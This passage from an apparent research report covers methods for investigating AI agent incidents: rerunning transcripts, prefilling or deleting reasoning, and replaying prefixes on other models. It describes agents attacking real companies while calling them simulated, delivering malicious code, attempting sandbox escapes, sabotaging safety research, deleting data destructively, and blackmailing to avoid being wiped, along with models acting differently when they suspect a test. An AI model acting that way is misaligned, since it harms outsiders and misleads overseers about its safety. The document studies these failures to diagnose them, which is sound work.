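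The persistence of the attack in AISI's replays is the hardest result to explain. One explicit line about the server stopped the upload in Anthropic's reruns, but a summary stating that real people would suffer the consequences did not stop the attack in AISI's. Several differences could account for this. Anthropic's line appeared in the latest tool output, whereas AISI's statements were scattered through a long document. Anthropic restarted the model before it had committed to the attack, and AISI restarted it partway through one. Anthropic's reruns also lasted only five turns, compared with up to 50 in AISI's. Even in those five turns, the model searched for another way to upload the package in 22% of Anthropic's reruns. Adding Anthropic's line to AISI's replays and extending Anthropic's reruns to 50 turns would show which of these differences matter.

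Järviniemi and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap between answers and actions: alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They can't test this without information about how Anthropic trained the model. Investigators could run a simpler experiment with only the model. They could require the agent to answer the question about harm during the run, just before each action that affects an outsider, and then let it continue. If the attacks become rare, the agent had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it during the task. If the agent acknowledges the harm and attacks anyway, or starts to deny the harm so that it can attack, reminding it to think about consequences won't be enough. The internal model's 210 broken promises suggest that, for that model at least, denial is the more likely outcome.

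## Rewriting the agent's own reasoning

The edits described so far changed the material the agent worked with. Investigators can also keep that material the same and change what the agent wrote about it. In the disk-space run, they would keep the task, logs and database, and change only the sentence at action 114 where the agent called the database abandoned.

If $c$ is the reasoning the agent writes after the prefix $x$, the harm rate is

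$$r(x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(Z=1 \mid x, c).$$

New evidence changes $x$, and with it both what the agent thinks and what it does after thinking it. An edit to the reasoning fixes part of $c$ and leaves $x$ as it was, so it tests only the step from thought to action. Investigators can make such an edit in three ways:

- They can delete a sentence by cutting the text just before it and letting the model write on. Reruns in which the model makes the same point in other words don't count as deletions.
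- They can replace the sentence, for example with "this database has recent entries", and resample from there.
- They can prefill a new thought, writing the opening of the next stretch of reasoning before the model has written any of it.

After a deletion, the model writes all the new text. Replacements and prefills may be off-policy, meaning the model would have been unlikely to write them at that point.

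### Prefills at the research model's stopping point

Anthropic prefilled the internal research model's reasoning at action 1,238, where the model had originally recognised a real company and stopped attacking it. Each rerun lasted up to ten turns.

| Opening of the model's reasoning | Reruns that de-escalated |
|---|---|
| No prefill | 5.5% |
| A neutral thought | 14% |
| A statement that the situation is real | 100% |
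| A statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The neutral thought is the right baseline for the other two prefills because any prefill replaces what the model was about to write and makes it continue from text it didn't write. The neutral thought does this without indicating whether the company is real. Relative to that baseline, the statement that the situation is real adds 86 percentage points, and the statement about a simulation removes 14. The simulation statement would appear to remove only 5.5 points if it were compared with no prefill.

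Anthropic doesn't report the number of reruns or the wording of the prefills, so the rise from 5.5% to 14% could be due to chance or to the wording. Unlike a neutral prefill such as "Let me continue", one such as "let me take stock of what this system is" prompts the model to reconsider, which might be enough to produce a few extra stops.

The 100% shows what happens when the recognition is present, and the original run depended on how often the model produces it unprompted. Let $q$ be the share of unedited reruns in which the model writes that the company is real, and let $d_1$ and $d_0$ be the de-escalation rates with and without that thought. Then

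$$0.055 = q\,d_1 + (1-q)\,d_0.$$

If natural thoughts have the same effect as the prefilled ones, $d_1 = 1$ and $d_0 = 0$, so the model should recognise the company in about 5.5% of unedited reruns and stop in exactly those. Anthropic could easily check this with reruns it already has, but it hasn't published how many contain the recognition and how many of those stop. If the model recognised the company in 20% of them, it would stop in at most 28% of those cases, and the prefill would greatly overstate the effect of a natural recognition.

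### Why a deleted idea comes back

A prefill can show that a thought is enough to change the action. To find out whether the agent needed a thought it actually had, investigators have to remove the thought, but models tend to generate it again because everything that led to it is still in the prefix. If investigators delete the sentence in which the disk-space agent calls the database abandoned, the agent will probably say the same thing a few lines later, since it has just read that nobody has logged in for a year.

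*Thought Branches* studies blackmail in a 2025 scenario where a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers took 20 stretches of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models and drew 100 continuations at every sentence. They started with the counterfactual importance measure of Bogdan and colleagues, which counts only reruns where the new sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original $S_i$. Two sentences count as different if the similarity between their numerical representations is below the median.

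They then measured each sentence's resilience:

1. Resample from the sentence's position and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original, wherever it appears in the continuation.
2. If it is similar enough, the idea has survived. Add one to the score, move to the new sentence's position and resample from there.
3. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

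A stricter version of the importance measure uses only reruns in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

With the ordinary measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. With the stricter one, sentences that set out a plan were the most important, while statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect. The importance of these statements was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points for an outcome with two possibilities near 50%. They were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds.

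The result for plans is weaker than it looks, because keeping only reruns in which an idea never returns selects on what happened after the edit. A rerun that never mentions a plan to blackmail is almost by definition a rerun without blackmail, whatever the deleted sentence contributed. But this selection would more likely exaggerate an effect than hide one, so the small figure for self-preservation is more convincing. The labelling rules should also have raised that figure, since they put plans that stressed survival in the self-preservation category.

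The researchers call this a null finding and don't claim that the models lacked a drive to survive. The announcement of the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so a model could act on it without writing a sentence about survival. But the experiment does undermine the practice of quoting such a sentence from a transcript as the reason for the blackmail.

### Handwritten and resampled insertions

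*Thought Branches* also tested insertions that might deter the model: sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns, consequences, alternatives, a pause, or a question about the current approach. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in a different run. For the on-policy version, the researchers sampled many sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

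The three off-policy kinds changed the blackmail rate very little, and not in a consistent direction. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, for some targets eliminating the blackmail altogether. The researchers also looked at the text immediately after each insertion:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Model ignored it | Acknowledged it but kept its plan | Changed its plan |
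|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often. Yet it changed its plan about equally often after all four, so being ignored can't fully explain why the off-policy sentences had so little effect on the blackmail rate. The new plan wasn't necessarily better. In one example, a handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?" shifted the model from considering the executive's passcode to considering how to use the affair against him.

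The model acts only on the text, so the same words in the same place produce the same distribution of continuations whether a person typed them or the model sampled them. The advantage of resampling must therefore come from which words end up there. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" followed a plain statement about who held the passcode, which left nothing to be unsure about. The resampled "However, that's speculative" followed a far-fetched scheme and was a valid objection to it. Some of the gap between on-policy and off-policy text may therefore come from how relevant the remarks were to the text before them.

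The pattern also depends on the task. On maths problems, the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences and only 9.2% of handwritten ones.

Incident investigators should therefore take wording from the model's own samples where possible. Rare thoughts take many reruns to collect. If the research model recognises the company in 5.5% of reruns, collecting 50 natural recognitions takes about 900. If a model never has the thought at that point, a prefill is the only way to test it.

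### Why the prefill looks so much stronger

Anthropic's prefill worked every time, while most handwritten insertions in *Thought Branches* had almost no effect, probably mainly because of the difference in content. "I'm not sure" gives a model no new reason to stop. "This is a real company" resolves the one question on which the research model's excuses depended, whether the target was real. That model had usually written that it would not attack a target it knew to be real. The blackmailing models had no similar misunderstanding to correct, because they were already treating the person they threatened as real within the scenario.

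Although Anthropic's researchers wrote the prefill, its content was also close to on-policy, because the company's name was in the transcript and the model had reached the same conclusion at the same point in the original run. The prefill came at the start of the reasoning, before the model had begun a new argument for continuing, whereas the blackmail insertions came in the middle of one.

A flat statement that the target is real may also affect an agent differently from a hedged one. Mythos 5's own remarks that its target might be real tended to be hedged, and they hardly affected its attacks in Anthropic's reruns. In 76% of its severely harmful runs in Anthropic's rebuilt capture-the-flag scenario, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but called the people bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that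 both the infrastructure and the people were real.

That pattern has two possible explanations. Mythos 5 may do harm only if it first believes that somebody or something is fake, or it may decide to go ahead and then write whatever excuse the evidence still allows. Prefilling the harmful runs with an unhedged statement that the person or thing is real would help to separate the two. If Mythos 5 then stopped, the excuse had helped cause the harm. If it explained the statement away, the excuse was more likely a product of the decision. The same comparison on the research model, with "this is a real company" in one condition and "this may be a real company" in the other, would show how much of the 100% was due to certainty.

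### Knowledge or a command

A prefilled recognition that the target is a real company could stop an agent because the agent now believes it, or because the sentence reads like the start of a decision to stop. Models continue text the way such text usually continues. Stories and safety training often include an agent that suddenly notes, in the middle of a break-in, that its victim is a real company, and the next line is nearly always that it must stop. In the original run, the recognition also came with a ruling that the company was out of scope. If Anthropic's prefill included any of that ruling, the 100% result partly measures whether the model follows its own stated plan.

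Separating the fact from the decision takes at least four prefills. For the disk-space agent, whose logs already show that morning's orders, they could be:

| Prefill | States the fact | States a decision |
|---|---|---|
| "The log covers the period since midnight." | No | No |
| "Customers placed orders through this database this morning." | Yes | No |
| "I will leave this database alone." | No | Yes |
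| "Customers placed orders through this database this morning, so I will leave it alone." | Yes | Yes |

If the second line prevents nearly as many deletions as the fourth, stating the fact is enough to change what the agent does. If only the lines that state a decision prevent deletions, the agent is following an instruction written in its own voice. The fact has to be in the transcript already. Otherwise the agent may look for the orders, fail to find them and discard the thought, or the researchers will have changed the agent's evidence as well as its reasoning.

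It is hard to write a recognition that doesn't also imply a decision. Words such as "wait", "actually" and "however" signal a change of course before any fact is stated, and "real people" carries a moral emphasis that "the users in this table" doesn't. The best source is a recognition that occurred naturally in one of the model's own reruns, cut off before the model starts to say what follows from it. Investigators can check each candidate by showing it, without its context, to another model and asking what the writer will do next. They would discard candidates that give the answer away. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check for the opposite purpose, discarding inserted passages from which a second model could not predict the intended answer. Investigators should also use several wordings, because the effect of a single sentence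 may come from one word.

Even a plain fact may act as a trigger, so researchers need to test separately whether the agent understood it. An agent that understands its target is real should combine that fact with other information. If the transcript also contains a signed agreement in which the real company invites the test, this agent has no reason to stop, while an agent responding only to the phrase will stop anyway. An agent that understands should also show concern about the files it has already downloaded, and it shouldn't break into another real company a few turns later. Anthropic's ten-turn reruns could show early signs of this, but Anthropic published only whether the model de-escalated.

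### When the model notices the insertion

The agent may also recognise that a thought isn't its own. Wang and colleagues call this prefill awareness and measured it with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects, then asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged untouched text. With more explicit questions and room to reason, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

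Opus 4.5 also returned to its usual preference after 48.6% of the insertions into its reasoning, in many cases without identifying them as foreign. A mismatch in style mainly made models more likely to detect the inserted text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly made them more likely to reject it.

This kind of resistance can make a thought look causally unimportant when the model has only overruled it. It can't explain Anthropic's result for the statement that the situation was real, because the model didn't overrule that statement in any rerun. Awareness of being tested could still have contributed in another way, if the model took the inserted sentence as a warning from whoever was running the exercise.

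Investigators should ask the model directly, on a separate branch, whether its reasoning was altered, because it may not mention an alteration unprompted. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models simply to continue an altered conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the alteration, and they did so rarely. Investigators should also ask the same question about unedited reasoning to measure false alarms, and inspect the raw text that reaches the model. In one of the experiments, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in replies by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written those replies.

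### Whether written reasoning drives the action at all

These experiments would not help explain an agent's actions if the chain of thought only described decisions made elsewhere in the network, and some evidence suggests that this can happen. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers replaced a model's internal activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a matched run without reasoning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, this should make the original answer less likely. The replacement often barely reduced that likelihood, especially for factual questions, although parts of the reasoning did matter in some arithmetic and logic problems.

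Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until no detected mention of testing was left. The main model still used 7.0% more type hints in the test-like tasks, and a smaller model used 65.3% more. An idea can therefore still influence behaviour after every detected mention of it is removed, but the experiment doesn't show how common this is, because training had built the habit in.

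Other results suggest the opposite. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and that injecting it made such behaviour rarer. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models their own reasoning on multiple-choice questions and forced an immediate answer. Full reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points over no reasoning. The same number of random tokens changed accuracy by about four points at most, and reasoning from a different question either didn't help or lowered it. The original tokens in shuffled order raised it by at most 11 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the reasoning. These controls would also suit experiments that prefill an agent's reasoning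 when replaying an incident, which need control text that matches the prefill in length and style but is neutral in meaning.

Some of these findings may differ because the tasks differed in difficulty. Dhoot repeated an earlier study with 11 models and found that models often follow a simple hint without admitting it, but rarely do so when using the hint takes computation. A model can choose option B without writing anything down, but it is much harder to find an account, a mail provider and a way past a bot check over a thousand actions without working through the steps in text. This is a good reason to take an agent's written plans seriously as causes of its actions. It is a weaker reason to trust a short remark like "this is simulated", which takes no working out and could perhaps be removed with as little effect as the blackmailing models' remarks about survival. Deliberately staged reasoning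 seems less of a worry for now, because OpenAI found that current reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought.

Hidden influences can also be spread across many sentences. In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers picked 40 cases in which the reasoning reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied growing portions of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as they included more of the reasoning. With the hint present, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it reconsidered its reasoning less. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", a real but biased process rather than a justification made up afterwards.

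This plausibly describes the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model, in most of its actions, described the evidence as simulated. Deleting one such passage would achieve little, because hundreds of others would remain. Investigators would have to remove the claim throughout the transcript, keep the model from writing it again, and compare the result with that of removing an equally frequent but irrelevant remark. Anthropic has published no deletion experiment of this kind. Its prefills show that a written recognition can stop the research model, but not whether the written claim of a simulation kept either model going.

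### Hidden and locked reasoning

Anthropic can write into its own models' hidden reasoning, but many developers' public interfaces don't let outsiders do this. For closed models that didn't allow it, Wang and colleagues switched off the real reasoning and wrote an imitation thinking block at the start of the visible reply. They acknowledge that this isn't equivalent to writing into the real reasoning. A model may stick to what is in the visible reply because it treats that text as something it has already told the user.

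An outsider can instead edit text that the agent wrote for itself outside its reasoning, such as a notes file or a compaction summary. AISI's clarifications were edits of this kind, which fall somewhere between giving the agent new evidence and giving it a new thought. These edits can show whether an agent acts on a fact it has apparently recorded, but not what happens when the fact enters its reasoning just before it acts.

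To delete part of an agent's reasoning, investigators only need to be able to restart the model and read what it writes, not insert their own text. They can't do this where the developer shows only summaries of the reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that external evaluators need deeper access, including to models' internals, to deal with evaluation awareness both inside and outside the written reasoning. Even without that access, it would help incident investigations if the developer ran prefills written by outsiders and published the exact wording with the counts.

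## Running the same prefix on other models

Investigators can also have a different model continue from the same prefix. Developers do this mainly to find out whether a newer model would have stopped where the old one did harm. In the invented disk-space run, the agent deleted the database in 75% of continuations from action 114. If a newer model deletes it in 10% of continuations from the same prefix, switching models at action 114 would probably have saved the database.

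It doesn't follow that the newer model is safer overall. The overall harm rate of a model $M$ is

$$R_M = \sum_x P_M(x)\,r_M(x),$$

and both factors depend on the model. Replaying the old model's transcript on the new one measures the new model's harm rate at positions the old model reached. The new model might never reach those positions, or it might get into trouble in situations that the old model handles well.

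Replaying transcripts in which the old model failed also favours the new model. Suppose two models each delete a database in 2% of their runs, the old one when nobody has logged in for a year and the new one when the database's name contains "old". Whichever model's failures were replayed, the other would look almost faultless. Anthropic acknowledges this bias in its system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5.

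### Text written by another model

In a cross-model replay, all the earlier reasoning and commands are off-policy for the model being tested. That model may continue a harmful plan because the transcript shows it already doing so, or it may reject the plan because the text doesn't read like its own. The first effect raises the harm rate and the second lowers it, and investigators usually can't tell which is larger.

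*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found the first effect in a simulated stock-trading task. Recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the same models continued from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A model's harm rate when continuing another model's prefix can therefore be well above the rate in its own runs.

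A model may also resist another model's reasoning without having noticed a mistake in it. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* extended the hint experiment from *Thought Branches* to other models. The experimenter pasted the hinted reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into two smaller models that hadn't seen the hint. A smaller model of the same lineage then chose the hinted answer in 93% of samples, up from 29%. A Qwen model with different training went from 31% to 77%. On some questions Qwen resisted, but it also resisted correct reasoning that contradicted the answer it already favoured. The experiment covered only 36 multiple-choice questions, but it suggests that a model which abandons another model's attack may have been inclined to do something else anyway, without recognising what was wrong with the attack.

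Researchers can have a model outside the comparison write the prefixes, so that no tested model is given its own text. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* did this with records of an agent that had begun to sabotage a research project. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the four started any sabotage in the tests without such a record. UK AISI notes that one model may inherit another's work in real use. The continuation test is direct evidence about that situation, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would start sabotage by itself.

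Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on internal coding sessions from both models in which the original model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. Researchers cut each session just before that action and had both models generate the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets of prefixes, so the choice of prefixes can't explain which model did better. But the size of its advantage depended heavily on which model's sessions were used. Both models acted destructively in fewer than half of the samples, even though every prefix had led to a destructive action in the original session.

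Mythos Preview thus did better than Opus 4.6 at avoiding destructive actions but worse at abandoning sabotage, so neither replay test alone would have been enough to show which model was safer. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had continued the sabotage in 12% of cases.

### Nine models at three decision points

For its September report, Anthropic replayed the three main incidents on nine Claude models. The researchers cut the transcripts at the points where Mythos 5 committed to its plan (action 67), where the internal research model began to engage the machines near its old target (action 764), and where Opus 4.7 found the real company (action 1,816). Each model then generated a single turn. The table gives the approximate share of turns in which a model did not proceed.

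| Model | Mythos 5 transcript | Research model transcript | Opus 4.7 transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the transcript | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 22–27% | 47–49% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 47–49% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back most consistently. Opus 5 always held back on the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never on the research model's transcript. The older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back most often on the research model's transcript, in about 85% of turns, so newer models were not reliably more careful there.

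Anthropic doesn't explain the result for Opus 5. By action 764, the research model had concluded that the internet was a sealed replica, and Opus 5 may have accepted that conclusion. When the researchers asked right after this step whether the reasoning had been biased, Opus 5 nearly always answered that it had. It could apparently recognise the bias when asked, but it acted on the conclusion anyway. Investigators could test whether Opus 5 was relying on the earlier conclusion by removing it from the prefix and checking whether Opus 5 starts to hold back.

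"Not proceeding" is also an imprecise measure. Mythos 5 proceeded in about 77% of these single turns, but it acted outside its sandbox in only about 45% of the five-turn reruns from the same action. Proceeding must therefore include steps milder than leaving the sandbox, such as adopting the plan. A model that looks around for one turn and attacks on the next also counts as not proceeding.

The researchers also had all nine models continue for up to ten actions from action 1,238, where the research model had originally stopped its attack. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of reruns, the research model in 5.5% and Mythos 5 in under 1%. The other six, including Opus 5, never stopped. Anthropic therefore lists this transcript as the exception to the improvement in its newer models.

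The 14% is surprisingly low for Mythos 5.1, which had held back in 75% of single turns at action 764 of the same transcript. The measures differ, but ten actions should give a model more chances to stop than one. The later prefix contains more than 400 additional actions in which the agent treats its neighbours as legitimate targets. That history probably makes stopping harder, as Anthropic's experiments with scope reminders also suggest. Mythos 5.1 might rarely have created such a history itself, in which case the 14% is weak evidence of how it would behave in a run of its own.

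### Scenarios run from the start

Anthropic let each model produce its own history in the rebuilt scenarios. Models could solve the capture-the-flag tasks only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious artifact, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. It used a second set of tasks, in ordinary software and data work, to measure how often models tried to escape their sandbox.

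The table also gives the rates at which models tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 100 scenarios, from Järviniemi and colleagues. Those scenarios open with compaction summaries that the tested models did not write either, but the summaries described failed attempts at the assigned task, so no model had to continue a competitor's attack.

| Model | Severe harm, capture the flag (Anthropic) | Attempted sandbox escape (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
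|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32% |

These results support the replays' main finding that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much less harm than Mythos 5. But in the capture-the-flag scenario, both did more harm than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If each model had 150 runs, the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.6 is only just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Even so, this scenario provides no evidence that newer Claude models are safer than those from before Mythos 5, although the sandbox figures show a fairly steady improvement. Anthropic describes Mythos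 5 as its worst production model in all of these tests, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often.

Mythos 5.1's rates of 33% and 0.3% measure different things, so they don't conflict. Faking an identity is enough to count in Anthropic's scenario, whereas the AISI figure counts only attempts to deliver malicious code. Anthropic's simulator also actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic has reservations even about the precise ranking of models, because it depends on how the simulator works.

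### Whether more capable models fail less

More capable models should be better at recognizing that a website is real or that a company never agreed to a test. If the incidents happened because models misunderstood their situation, the problem might go away as models become more capable, without any work aimed at fixing it.

AISI's results are evidence against this. Attempted deliveries rose from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5, and from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra. Souly and colleagues had earlier reported nearly the same rise across the three OpenAI models, from 0% to 6% to 29%.

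The models' reasoning suggests why. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mainly cited practical barriers, such as failing to get an email account or to pass a bot check. The other five mainly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues call this classification indicative, since many transcripts mixed several reasons. But it makes GPT-5.5's 0% much less reassuring. The rate of completed attacks has two factors:

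$$P(\text{completes}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{gets through} \mid \text{tries}).$$

The rate of completed attacks depends on a model's ability as well as its willingness. A model that attempts an attack in 60% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts completes one in 6% of runs. An equally willing successor that succeeds in 90% of its attempts completes one in 54% of runs. Evaluators should therefore also count the earlier steps. For example, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver malicious code, and it often ran out of room before it could continue.

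The rise in GPT-6 Astra doesn't seem to come from a failure to understand the rules either. The model often reasoned about the scope of the exercise, and sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope. In ten scenarios, Souly and colleagues added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The model had often justified its attacks by saying that nobody had explicitly forbidden them, so the added line helped more by removing that excuse than by clarifying the rules.

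Capability doesn't make the failures inevitable, though. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only about one of 300 runs, and a lack of skill can't explain the low rate. According to Anthropic, it equals or exceeds Mythos 5 in the company's internal cybersecurity tests and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card.

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic made the necessary exploits easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task) attacked in 38% of runs. Ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked, so the difference is very unlikely to come from capability.

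Comparing successive releases can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers change the training as well. A better test would keep the model fixed and remove the barriers. Researchers could give Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a working email account and a way past the bot check, then rerun AISI's scenarios. If the attacks became common, the barriers had been keeping these models' rates low, and those rates would be weak evidence of how successors that can get through without help would behave.

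### Better training or awareness of being tested

The newer Claude models may do less harm because Anthropic trained them better, or because they suspect that someone is testing their alignment (evaluation awareness). Evaluation awareness probably lowers the measured harm rate, whereas simulation awareness probably raises it. GPT-6 Astra's 32% could therefore be too high and Mythos 5.1's 0.3% too low, which would make the real gap between them smaller than the measured one.

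Anthropic has some experimental evidence for better training. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for certain outcomes on practice tasks. Some of these tasks are impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and the model earns the reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of such tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake.

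To measure the effect, the researchers compared the final Mythos 5 with a version trained on more alignment tasks, both continued from the same checkpoint midway through training. A grader scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with more alignment tasks about 2.8. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. The final training of Mythos 5 also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, so the alignment tasks may not account for the whole difference between the two versions. Anthropic doesn't report how often each version suspected it was being tested. Practice at accepting failure could have made the model more careful in general, or better at recognising tasks designed to tempt it.

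The case for evaluation awareness rests on the correlation mentioned earlier. In AISI's scenarios, the newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and attacked much less. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. Mythos 5 could thus often recognise the test when prompted, but it seldom mentioned the possibility while working, and it attacked in most runs.

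Suppose a newer model is as willing to attack as Mythos 5 but never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share $a$ of runs, its delivery rate is $0.6(1-a)$. For Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, $a$ must be 99.5%, so evaluation awareness alone can explain the lower rate only if the model suspected a test in almost every run. Its written reasoning can't rule this out, because a model may suspect a test without writing so, but a combination of evaluation awareness and lower willingness seems more likely.

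Other results suggest at least some real improvement. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they said the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm once they had reached it. In the single-turn replays, the models read text from real incidents, so there were no simulator mistakes to reveal a test. Mythos 5.1 still held back in 75% to 85% of those turns. But a transcript of an agent about to attack a stranger may look like an alignment test even when it comes from a real incident, and Anthropic hasn't published how often the models suspected a test in these replays.

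General alignment scores aren't enough to show whether two models will behave alike in a particular scenario. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In the later capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8, and in AISI's scenarios it tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing only the suspicion. In Mythos 5.1, they could resample any reasoning that mentions a test until the mention is gone. As a control, they could remove an equally frequent but irrelevant remark in the same way. Voiced suspicion is holding the model back if attempted deliveries then climb towards 60%, but not if they stay near 0.3%. In Mythos 5, researchers could insert a suspicion from the model's own samples and measure how far the 60% rate falls. Neither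 edit changes suspicion that the model doesn't write down, so researchers with access to the models' internals should also try to suppress it there.

This experiment would work best on the two continuations of the Mythos 5 checkpoint, because they share most of their training. If the version trained on more alignment tasks still did less harm after researchers suppressed both versions' suspicion of being tested, the tasks would have done more than improve its ability to spot a test. Outsiders can't run the experiment because Anthropic released only one version.

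## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

By now the investigators have a harm rate for the unedited prefix and one for each edit. They have to find an explanation of the harmful action that fits all of these rates, because almost any single rate is consistent with at least two explanations.

### What each pattern of results supports

| Pattern in the reruns | Verdict it supports | Rival explanation it leaves open |
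|---|---|---|
| The action rarely recurs, even from just before it happened | Chance | The rerun lacks something that caused the action, such as a slow server |
| One added fact stops the action and a placebo edit does not | Missing information | The agent took the fact as a warning, or had explained away weaker evidence of it |
| Facts about the harm change little, but a statement that the agent lacks permission stops the action | Unclear permission | The agent knew it lacked permission and obeys only explicit orders |
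| A rule stops the action as the latest message, but less often once the agent has taken more turns | Momentum | The agent gives more weight to recent text of any kind |
| The agent acknowledges the harm and acts about as often as when it does not | Disregard of known harm | The agent believed it had permission, or its acknowledgement was an empty hedge |
| Placebo edits move the rate as much as real ones, or the intervals are too wide | Undetermined | Any of the above |

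More than one row can apply to an incident. The Mythos 5 incident, for example, fits both momentum and disregard of known harm. Biased reasoning has no row because its results can look like those of missing information. The best way to identify it is to check whether a fresh copy of the model reads the same evidence correctly.

Anthropic summarised its three main cases differently, with a chart that rates each model from green to red on three questions. Mythos 5 gets red for ignoring strong evidence that the internet was real, and Opus 4.7 gets green on the same question because it accepted that its target was real. Anthropic calls these ratings subjective. They help show how worried the company is, but they don't distinguish how serious a finding is from how well the evidence supports it.

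### An invented case from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to clear a test database. The agent has passwords for both the test database and the production database, and it deletes the production one, which holds live customer data. Its reasoning never mentions production, so the company's engineers suspect that it confused the two.

For each version of the prefix, investigators restart the agent 60 times from its last turn before it deleted the production database. They count the reruns in which it sends a command that deletes the database.

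| Change | Exact text | Deletions out of 60 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36 | 47% to 71% |
| Placebo edit to the tool output | "DATABASE VERSION 16" | 35 | 46% to 70% |
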